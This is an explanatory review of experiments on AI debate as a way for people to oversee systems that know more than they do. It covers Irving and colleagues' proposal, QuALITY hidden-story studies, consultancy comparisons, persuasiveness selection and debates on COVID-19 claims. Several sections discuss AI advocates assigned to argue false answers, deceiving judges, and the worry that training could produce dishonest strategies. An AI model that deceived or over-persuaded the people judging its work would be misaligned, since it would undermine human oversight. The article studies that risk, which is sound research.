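# Does AI debate improve human judgement? The experiments and what they show

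## What the experiments ask and how they are built

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge is usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model. AI safety researchers devised debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a related line of research, closer to psychology, each person talks with a single AI system, and researchers record what the person believes before and after the conversation. Both kinds of experiment test whether the procedure improves people's judgement. They also investigate the cause of any improvement, which could be the information people gained, an apparent expert telling them the answer, or the back-and-forth itself.

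People now have to judge AI answers they cannot check, and this is the practical problem behind the experiments. Mathematicians faced this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers. The next day the company withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Not every paper came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty number theory papers, thought seven relevant and found just one formally verified. Buzzard is a specialist and had a proof checker for at least part of the material. Somebody who asks an AI system about a diagnosis or a climate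 statistic usually has neither the expertise nor such a tool.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a person can give useful feedback to a system whose work is beyond their competence. The problem affects training as well as everyday use. Developers commonly tune AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings guide its training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

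### The debate proposal and its premise

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed turning the supervision problem into a game. Two AI agents are given a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information as the winner. Developers would train the agents to win this zero-sum game, much as programs have learned Go by playing against copies of themselves.

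In their example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday, one naming Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows only one line through the tree of all possible arguments. But if both agents are strong, each will have steered towards its most promising points, so how that line ends is evidence about the whole tree.

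Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, suggests how far debate could extend a judge's reach. If the judge is a fast algorithm H that takes a statement and returns yes or no, then on its own it can settle only questions q for which it can compute H(q) directly. With one agent to propose a solution x, it can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is yes", because it only has to check a solution, not find one. With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is yes", so a claim wins only if it survives every objection. Further rounds add more alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory,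 however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers is an example of how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points it out. Alice then splits that half, Bob points out a wrong count again, and so on. About forty steps reduce a range of a trillion numbers to a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total Alice gave, and then whether the last number is prime.

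Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes a judge who never errs on the last step and agents who never miss a good reply. When people judge arguments in ordinary language, the proposal rests on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent trained to win has a reason to be honest. They write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter, and they describe one way it could fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If an agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the rebuttal may depend on a premise that both agents accept but the judge rejects. The only experiment in the 2018 paper used a small image classifier as the judge, so it could not test whether this happens with people.

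Irving and Askell (2019) concluded in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people can show whether people judge well enough. They described debate as an amplifier of a judge's strengths and biases. It improves the answers of a judge who can follow arguments they could not have come up with alone, but if a judge welcomes any evidence for a prejudice, a well-trained debater has every reason to supply more of it. They suggested that there may be a threshold of ability between these two cases, but did not claim to know which side of it people fall on. They also acknowledged that the threshold is only an intuition and could differ for each kind of question.

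Language models could not sustain a real debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Most of their requirements for a good test still apply now that AI systems can debate. The experimenters have to know the right answer, or they cannot score the judge. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest side will win simply because the other answer is obviously wrong. The judge must be able to check at least some facts, since a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless. The hardest requirement is probably finding debaters who can lie well. If they lie badly, from reluctance or lack of practice, the honest side wins and debate looks more effective than it is. Irving and Askell also saw the opposite failure in an informal trial, where the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater did not notice,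 and the judge sided with the liar.

### From question to second answer

A typical experiment now starts with a question that has two possible answers. The experimenters know which answer is correct (the ground truth). They ask the judge to choose an answer and rate their confidence, often from 0 to 100, to record the judge's prior belief. They then randomly assign the judge to a condition, such as a debate or a conversation with one adviser. Afterwards, the judge answers again and gives a second confidence rating.

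In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compare each judge's final answer with their first, instead of using a separate group that gets no help. They also arrange for roughly half the judges in each condition to start with a correct belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one. If nearly everybody started wrong, few could be misled, and a procedure that merely made people guess would appear to improve their judgement.

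A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether people's answers would have shifted anyway when they were asked again. This problem is greatest when experimenters admit only people who hold a belief fairly firmly. A few of them will have rated their belief higher than they would on another day, and their second rating will drop even if nothing has changed their minds, an effect known as regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, accounts for this with a control group that talks to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

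The advocates must also have some advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving them a source that the judge cannot see, so that greater knowledge stands in for better reasoning. This is called information asymmetry. In the hidden-story studies, for example, the debaters have read a short story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the brief passages they quote. Carro and colleagues hide nothing, and instead have a strong model argue before people who are not experts in the field. If a judge succeeds because a debater quoted the decisive sentence, that does not show that the judge can follow reasoning more advanced than their own. Irving makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, saying that the debaters have to be better than the judge in some way, and that results for knowledge may not carry over to reasoning or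 to a practical skill such as wiring a house.

Using questions with known answers also limits how far the results apply. In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objects that the tests used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut. But it is hard to see where else the experimenters could have started, because without a known answer nobody can tell whether a judge improved or was merely persuaded.

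### What each comparison condition adds

A score after a debate means little unless it is compared with a score from another condition. The simplest such condition is no help, where the judge answers alone. A bare hint adds only an expert's answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show the words "The correct answer is", followed by one of the two options. A fact sheet gives every reader the same information in a fixed text. A single message is one AI-written argument that addresses the person's own reasons but allows no reply. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) identifies attention to those reasons as the difference between a dialogue and a static fact-check, but a single message has this feature too. In a dialogue, the person can also object and ask questions over several turns.

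Consultancy is a dialogue designed for testing, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge questions the consultant to try to find the truth. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Debate adds a second advocate, who argues for the other answer.

Some pairs of conditions differ in one respect only, and others in two or more.

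| Comparison | What changes | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| No help and bare hint | An expert's answer appears | How far people defer to the AI |
| No help and a fact sheet without a verdict | Facts appear | The effect of information |
| Bare hint and single message, both for the same answer | Facts and reasons appear, fitted to the person | The effect of information, tailoring included |
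| Single message and dialogue | The person can reply, and usually reads more | The effect of the exchange, if the information is equal |
| Bare hint and dialogue | Reasons and exchange appear together | Their joint effect only |
| Consultancy and debate | The other side appears, and so does rebuttal | Their joint effect only |
| Separate arguments for both answers, and debate | The advocates answer each other | The effect of rebuttal |

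Deference here means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without assessing the reasons. Only the bare hint isolates deference, because it gives no reasons to assess. In every condition that does give reasons, a person who agrees with the AI may have been convinced or may have deferred, and researchers can't tell which from the person's answer alone.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, but the two can differ both in how much argument judges see and in which answers they hear defended. Michael and colleagues dealt with the first difference by doubling the consultant's length limits, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. The second difference remains, because every judge of a debate hears someone defend the right answer, while half the judges in consultancy hear only the wrong one defended. Pallavi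 Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a win for debate over consultancy then shows little more than that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. A closer comparison would show judges a separate argument for each answer, leaving out only the advocates' replies to each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, have some of their participants read such a pair before a conversation with the AI.

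Comparing debate with no help has a different problem when the advocates can read a text that the judge cannot. The unaided judge sees none of the text, while a judge who watches the debate sees the passages the advocates quote. Part of any gain must then come from those passages, and a well-chosen set of extracts without any argument might have helped the judge as much.

Costello and colleagues instead start with a full dialogue and remove one element at a time. The explanations they consider are close to the three causes at issue here: what the AI writes, deference to the AI as a source, and the interaction. In one condition, they instruct the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In another, they tell participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, so that it seems less neutral. In a third, they replace the dialogue with a single message. If the effect shrinks,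 the missing element contributed to it. An unchanged effect shows only that the element wasn't necessary, not that it does nothing. For example, good evidence may make up for a missing conversation, but a conversation might still help where the evidence is weak.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of judges whose answer matches the ground truth. Judges can switch from a wrong answer to the right one (a correction) or from the right answer to a wrong one (a reversal). The change in accuracy is corrections minus reversals, so a modest gain can occur even when many judges switch in each direction.

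Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If judges are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure sorts answers into confidence bands ten points wide, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Michael and colleagues score judges by taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer and subtracting 0.05 for each time they chose to prolong the session. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct, while a judge who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and about −3.3 if wrong. Under this rule, judges score highest on average when they report the confidence they actually have.

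Studies of conversation often measure belief change instead. Participants rate a statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The difference between the two ratings captures small shifts that a choice between two answers would miss, but it does not measure accuracy. If ten people each drop from 90 to 70 on a false claim, the average change is 20 points, but all ten still think the claim more likely true than false. If they each drop from 52 to 48, the change is only 4 points, but all ten now think it more likely false than true. Also, a drop in the rating is an improvement only if the claim is false, and some conspiracies are real, as Costello and colleagues note.

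A procedure that persuades people easily may persuade them of falsehoods just as well. Truth advantage measures how many more people an advocate persuades when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define a version of it as the logarithm of the judge's belief in an advocate arguing for the truth, minus the logarithm of the judge's belief in the same advocate arguing for the falsehood. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. A result of zero means that the judge believes the advocate equally in both cases.

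Measuring persuasion requires a baseline, because people who are unsure sometimes switch answers by chance. When the adviser argues against a person's first answer, Jones and colleagues set the probability of a chance switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence from 0 to 1. This probability falls from one half for someone entirely unsure to zero for someone certain.

### An example with invented numbers

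Suppose 100 judges answer a question, 50 of them correctly, and then read a debate. Afterwards, 20 judges switch from the wrong answer to the right one and 8 switch from right to wrong, leaving 62 correct. Accuracy has risen by 12 points, though 28 judges changed their answers. Another procedure might also finish at 62, but with 40 corrections and 28 reversals, misleading more than three times as many judges.

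If the same judges instead had one adviser who was right on 80% of questions, and they copied its answer every time, they would average 80 right out of 100 without weighing any arguments. That is well above the 62 from the debate. If the adviser were right only half the time, copying it would yield 50. High accuracy after contact with an AI system is therefore a sign of good judgement only if it exceeds what copying would have produced.

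Even that may be too lenient. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple rule in which judges answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answer on the rest. Suppose the judges know the answers to 30 of 100 questions and would guess on the other 70. Alone, they would get about 65 right. If they copy the AI on those 70 and it is right on 80% of them, they get 30 + 56 = 86 right. Judges and AI together do better than either alone, even though nobody has assessed the AI's reasons.

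This is why consultancy assigns the consultant's side at random, so that a judge who always defers is right only about half the time. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its side, such a judge is as accurate as the model, and with a mostly truthful model can score highly without exercising any oversight. In debate, the judge cannot simply defer, because the two advocates give opposite answers and the judge has to find some other ground for choosing between them.

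## Debates about a story the judge has not read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested debate several times on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. Debate did not help judges in the earliest experiments but helped them a great deal in the latest. The most important change in design was that the later judges could not read the story. Newer AI models have long surpassed the ones used in these experiments, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

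### The QuALITY questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created *QuALITY* ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") to test whether language models could understand long texts. They hired 22 writers to read texts in full and write questions about them, each with four possible answers. Most of the texts are old science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and take about half an hour to read.

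Two groups of people then checked each question. One group had no time limit, and the other had the text for only 40 seconds, enough to skim or search for a word. A question counts as hard if most of the readers with 40 seconds got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions are hard. New readers with no time limit reached 93.5% accuracy on a sample of all the questions and 89.1% on the hard ones. The best language model at the time reached 55.4%.

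The set suits debate because it meets most of Irving and Askell's requirements. The right answer to each question is known, and the readers marked the most tempting wrong answer, so experimenters can pair the two. Few judges will have read the story, and debaters can support their claims by quoting it.

A few well-chosen quotations could settle many of these debates. Readers rated only 26% of the hard questions as needing a third of the text or more, though they rated 81% as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. *L-Eval* (2023), a test suite for models that read long texts, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions.

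### Written arguments, with the story at hand

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. Half the arguments defended the wrong answer. Writers earned a bonus of $0.10 when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended. Quanta Magazine later mistakenly attributed the arguments to language models.

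The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story during that time. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also saw the quotations chosen for both answers, and in a third they saw the arguments as well.

Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

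Lack of time does not seem to explain this. Judges who saw the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Mistrust may have played some part. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. But these 21 were no less accurate than the judges who used the arguments.

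Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that the arguments had failed because they were independent of each other, so neither side pointed out what was wrong with the other's case, as debaters are meant to. They therefore added a round of rebuttal in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers attacked the existing arguments and could add new quotations. Sixteen judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. As before, they had the story at hand. They had five minutes for each answer and could abstain if unsure.

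When judges saw the story and the quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time at the first stage and 72.2% at the second, after the rebuttals. They also gave more wrong answers with arguments, 20.7% at the second stage compared with 17.5% without. These differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The slight harm disappeared when the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

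Poor writing does not obviously explain the lack of benefit. Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and rebuttals an average of more than 7 out of 10, and judged that at least 85% of the rebuttals answered the arguments they targeted. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, used the same questions but did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument. Two debaters read the story and defended opposing answers. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine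 quotations so that the judge could rely on them. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then either continued the debate or ended it and gave a final probability for each answer. The judges started with almost no information about which answer was right, and in 91% of debates their initial probabilities lay between 45% and 55%.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter. They took 2.7 rounds on average against 4.0 for consultancies, were 68% as long, and revealed 3.5% of the story against 5.8%. Under the scoring rule described earlier, judges averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Answering 50% at once would have scored −1, so on average judges would have scored better by skipping the consultancy.

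Judges in consultancies made mistakes mainly when the consultant was defending the wrong answer. These consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers reviewed the mistaken judgements and found that in 52% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent wants to present that evidence. The mistakes in debates looked easier to fix. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked or misused good evidence, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after a change of mind, before anyone could respond.

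Judges were also better calibrated in debate, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.11 against 0.17. But when they were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

The researchers repeated both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human advocates, and debate had no advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as the human advocates had, and it often repeated passages it had already quoted. It was also a poor liar. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie clearly signals that the answer is wrong, while an honest consultant gives no signal that clear. Irving and Askell had foreseen this problem with bad liars.

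Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they found a benefit where the 2022 experiments had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not read the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

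The 2022 experiments compared judges who saw arguments with judges who did not, while Michael and colleagues compared judges who had two advocates with judges who had one. Their study had no condition in which judges saw quotations for both answers but no arguments. In the earlier experiments, judges in that condition had done at least as well as judges who saw a debate. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because two opposed advocates can be better than one unreliable advocate even if their arguments add nothing to the quotations.

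### A dispute over the result

In November 2023, the forum member habryka (2023) posted a link to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum under the title *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One commenter called the paper effectively a negative result, pointing out that the researchers tested four conditions and reported a significant difference in accuracy between only one pair of them, at p = 0.04. The commenter had not been optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect, and suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to use the word "promising" whatever the data showed.

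Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that he did consider the result positive and would have said in the paper if he thought otherwise. The team had expected human debate and human consultancy to differ and had made this their main comparison, so they did not correct for multiple tests. He also saw reasons to expect a small effect, since the judge's only disadvantage was not having read a half-hour story, and a persistent judge can learn a lot by questioning a consultant. More data would have been hard to collect, because each debate took around two hours of people's time in total. He thought the result was best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, which is why judges were penalised for extra rounds.

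A co-author added that more careful judges could probably reach at least 90% in debate. Two judges, Michael and the co-author, were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, but they were not typical judges because they had designed the procedure and practised it for months.

The statistical complaint is partly justified. Correcting for just two comparisons, one for human advocates and one for GPT-4, would raise the p-value to 0.08. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049) in an analysis that allows for some judges being better than others. Participants also had much more practice with debate, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and did not develop the consultancy condition until June. This may have widened the gap. On its own, the experiment is suggestive evidence that debate beats consultancy, and a larger one was needed.

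### AI debaters with verified quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid a QuALITY story from the judge, but they used only language models as advocates and tested both people and language models as judges.

These debates depend on verified quotations, because a judge who cannot see the story cannot check whether a debater is making up a different one. Debaters put their quotations between special marks, and a simple program labelled each quotation as verified if the same words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and as unverified if they did not. Judges were to trust only the verified ones. The program did not check whether the debater had chosen the quotations fairly or interpreted them correctly.

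A debate lasted three rounds. In each round both models wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words, and from the second round they could attack what the other had written. A consultant had 300 words per round, so judges read about the same amount either way. There were two versions of each procedure. In the static version, the human judge read a finished transcript. In the interactive version, the judge could also comment or put questions to the advocates after each round. (A consultancy needs somebody to ask the questions, so in static consultancy another language model did this on the judge's behalf.)

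The researchers recruited 30 human judges and, after a trial period, kept 21 based on how well they explained their decisions and agreed with one another. They did not select judges for accuracy, because accuracy cannot be measured in a real case where the answer is unknown. In the main test, the selected judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
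|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figure for people who could read the whole story comes from Pang and colleagues. It is probably too low for this test, because Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

Human judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy. The experiment by Michael and colleagues found the same advantage, but this time the evidence was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.001 in the static version and 0.048 in the interactive version. The 60% score for people with no help is less exact, because the researchers measured it later on 24 different questions. It is above 50%, so the wording of the answers may sometimes have revealed which one was correct.

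One way to put a number on the benefit is the share of the gap that debate closes between a judge with no help and a judge with the whole story:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

For GPT-4-Turbo this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%. On a larger set of 400 questions it was about 60%. Weaker judge models gained less from debate.

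Confident judgements were also more likely to be right. In static debates, people had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Pooling the votes of several judges on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Michael and colleagues attributed their success to three differences from the 2022 experiments: judges could ask questions, debates had no fixed length, and the story was hidden from the judge. These results show that the first two were not essential. People were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, and the debates had a fixed length of three rounds. With AI judges, accuracy was highest after only one or two rounds. Of the three differences, the hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation.

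It is less clear why AI debaters succeeded here when GPT-4 had shown no advantage for debate a few months earlier. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team had made the models good enough at debating for results to start to appear. But debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with people, which used a version of GPT-4 without any of their later improvements. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across their trials with GPT-4 models. Differences in the instructions to the models, or in the judges, may therefore matter as much as the models' skill.

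### More persuasive advocates

Training models to win debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would make them more persuasive, which would be dangerous if more persuasive models also misled judges more often. Michael and colleagues had found hints that more skilled arguers might help judges in debate but mislead them in consultancy. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues tested the effect directly by varying persuasiveness.

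They did this by selecting arguments, without training any model. In the main method, called best-of-N, a debater writes N versions of its next argument, for example 16. Another language model, also without access to the story, reads each version next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimates how likely a judge would be to side with the debater. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. This process does not depend on which answer is right, so it makes both sides more persuasive in the same way.

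To compare debaters, the researchers ran a tournament between 20 of them, made from four language models with different amounts of selection. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The researchers used Claude 2.1 with no selection as the reference debater and set its rating to zero. Their best debater, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions, had a rating of 141, which means it should beat the reference debater about 69% of the time. They also gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two measures its truth advantage.

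Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the AI judge was right more often for debaters with higher ratings. In consultancy, as consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

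Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers have already trained these models to be helpful and honest. The models start out arguing well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, selection also improves the opponent, which can quote a passage that the argument for the wrong answer leaves out.

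The evidence for the trend comes mostly from AI judges. The researchers tested only two weaker debaters with human judges, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5. People judged less accurately with these than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But the two weaker debaters were about equally useful to people even though their ratings were 139 points apart, so people and AI judges are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things. The trend was also weaker when different models selected and judged the arguments.

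The models' honesty training could also have made debate look better than it is. Some models conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the right one to the judge. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the most tempting wrong answer for each question, but they acknowledge that debate might not work with models intent on deceiving. Best-of-16 selection is also mild optimisation compared with long training, which might produce dishonest strategies that selection did not. Accuracy rose with persuasiveness over the range they tested, but the experiments don't show whether it would continue to rise.

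### Were the quotations enough?

The rise from 60% to 88% reflects the combined effect of the quoted passages and the arguments around them, and several findings suggest that the passages caused most of it.

The most direct evidence comes from a test by Khan and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, that compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments helped the debater on the wrong side. The same was true in consultancy. The researchers used both quotations and arguments in their main experiment because they thought this was more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

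They did not repeat this test with people. But Parrish and colleagues had made nearly the same comparison with human judges who could see the story, and they too found slightly lower accuracy when arguments accompanied the quotations. People in the 2024 experiment also seem to have relied mostly on the quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire partway through, 81% said they did. When judges were wrong after a debate, the most common reason, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

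Debaters with higher persuasiveness ratings also used more and longer verified quotations, and they invented fewer quotations. Judges may have become more accurate with these debaters because the arguments were better, or simply because they saw more of the story. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

The comparison with consultancy is more favourable to debate itself, because consultants also quote the story. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, but the judges still did worse, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and did not, so debaters need less evidence to make a point. If so, the exchange itself helps judges. But the choice of text could explain the difference just as well, because a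 consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that supports the right one. Giving people both sides' quotations without the arguments would have helped to decide between these explanations, but neither team did so.

Experiments can also test what debate contributes without hiding any text from the judge. Khan and colleagues tried this before they settled on QuALITY, though only with AI judges. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge on ten standard sets of questions, it was less accurate on all but one of them than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 models debated in front of the weaker Claude 2, the judge did no better than it had without the debate. The researchers thought Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and they may well be right. Later experiments have tested debate without a hidden text on people and on stronger AI judges.

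When the 2024 paper came out, a reader complained on a forum that its abstract overstated the result, because debates about a hidden story are a narrow case in which debaters and judge may be equally clever and differ only in what they have read. Dan Valentine, one of the lead authors, agreed that the team had not struck the right balance. He promised to change the abstract and said that debate needed testing in other domains. The published version names the QuALITY task and describes the judges as lacking information but otherwise as capable as the debaters. Debate is a good way for such judges to get facts they cannot look up. But every quotation gives them new information, so the 28-point gain does not show how much the arguments themselves helped, if they helped at all.

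## Debates about COVID-19 and climate claims

Judges in the hidden-story studies had no reason to care which answer was right, and most started close to 50%. On public controversies, people usually have an opinion before anyone argues with them. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that debate could fail when the judge already believes a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on topics of this kind in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and nobody hid a text from them. (The paper also reports a second study, with AI models as judges.)

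### Recruiting judges by what they believe

The researchers recruited English speakers in the United States and selected them partly for their beliefs. For COVID-19, they asked about the origin of the virus, how well vaccines work and whether masks help. They then compared people with mainstream views to sceptics. They also recorded age, gender, education, political stance, type of residence (urban, suburban or rural) and experience with language models.

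Selecting judges this way ensures that both camps are large enough to compare. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so the camps may also differ in politics, education or trust in AI, any of which could affect how judges respond to a debate. A judge's camp also doesn't determine their answer to a particular claim. Someone who doubts that masks work may have no opinion, or a correct one, about when coronaviruses circulate.

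Each judge assessed several claims, in either consultancies or debates. GPT-4o played every adviser, so the debates did not use a stronger model than the consultancies. The advisers knew nothing about the judge's background or beliefs, so they could not tailor their arguments to the judge in advance.

### One claim about winter viruses

One of the COVID-19 claims is that most coronaviruses peak in winter. The debater arguing against it cites a review in which some coronaviruses peak in winter but others, including SARS-CoV-2 and MERS-CoV, do not. The debater adds that coronaviruses in birds and pigs often spread at any time of year, and concludes that host species and environment both affect seasonality, so it is inaccurate to say that most peak in winter.

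A judge who begins 70% sure that the claim is true and hears only this argument might well drop to 40% and answer "false", because the argument names particular viruses and seems to rest on published research. But a few exceptions cannot refute a claim about a majority, and the argument gives no count of the coronaviruses on each side. It also includes animal viruses, when the judge may have been thinking only of those that infect people.

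In consultancy, the judge has to notice this without help. In a debate, the second adviser has an incentive to point it out, and the judge might finish at 65% and keep the original answer. Whether that outcome is better depends on the correct answer, which is harder to establish here than for a question about a story. A reader can check what happened in a story against its text, but whether this claim is true could depend on which coronaviruses one counts.

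### Accuracy in the two groups

Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19, about ten percentage points more often than after consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. On climate claims, debate's overall advantage was about four points.

Rahman and colleagues also compared the two groups using odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio here divides the odds for mainstream judges by the odds for sceptics. In debate it was 1.10, so the groups were almost equally accurate. In consultancy it was 0.70, so mainstream judges did worse. Working backwards from these results, and assuming groups of equal size, gives approximate accuracies for each group:

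| Judges, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | about 64% | about 69% | 4.7 points |
| Both groups | about 60% | 70.1% | about 10 points |

As the table shows, the two groups were almost equally accurate after the debates. Mainstream judges seem to have gained more because they had done so badly with a single consultant, even though they presumably knew more of the accepted facts. Their accuracy with the consultant was 56%, only slightly above the 50% they would have reached by copying the consultant every time.

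Perhaps mainstream judges were more willing to trust an AI system that sounded authoritative, and so followed it more often when it was wrong. But the difference between the groups in consultancy could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

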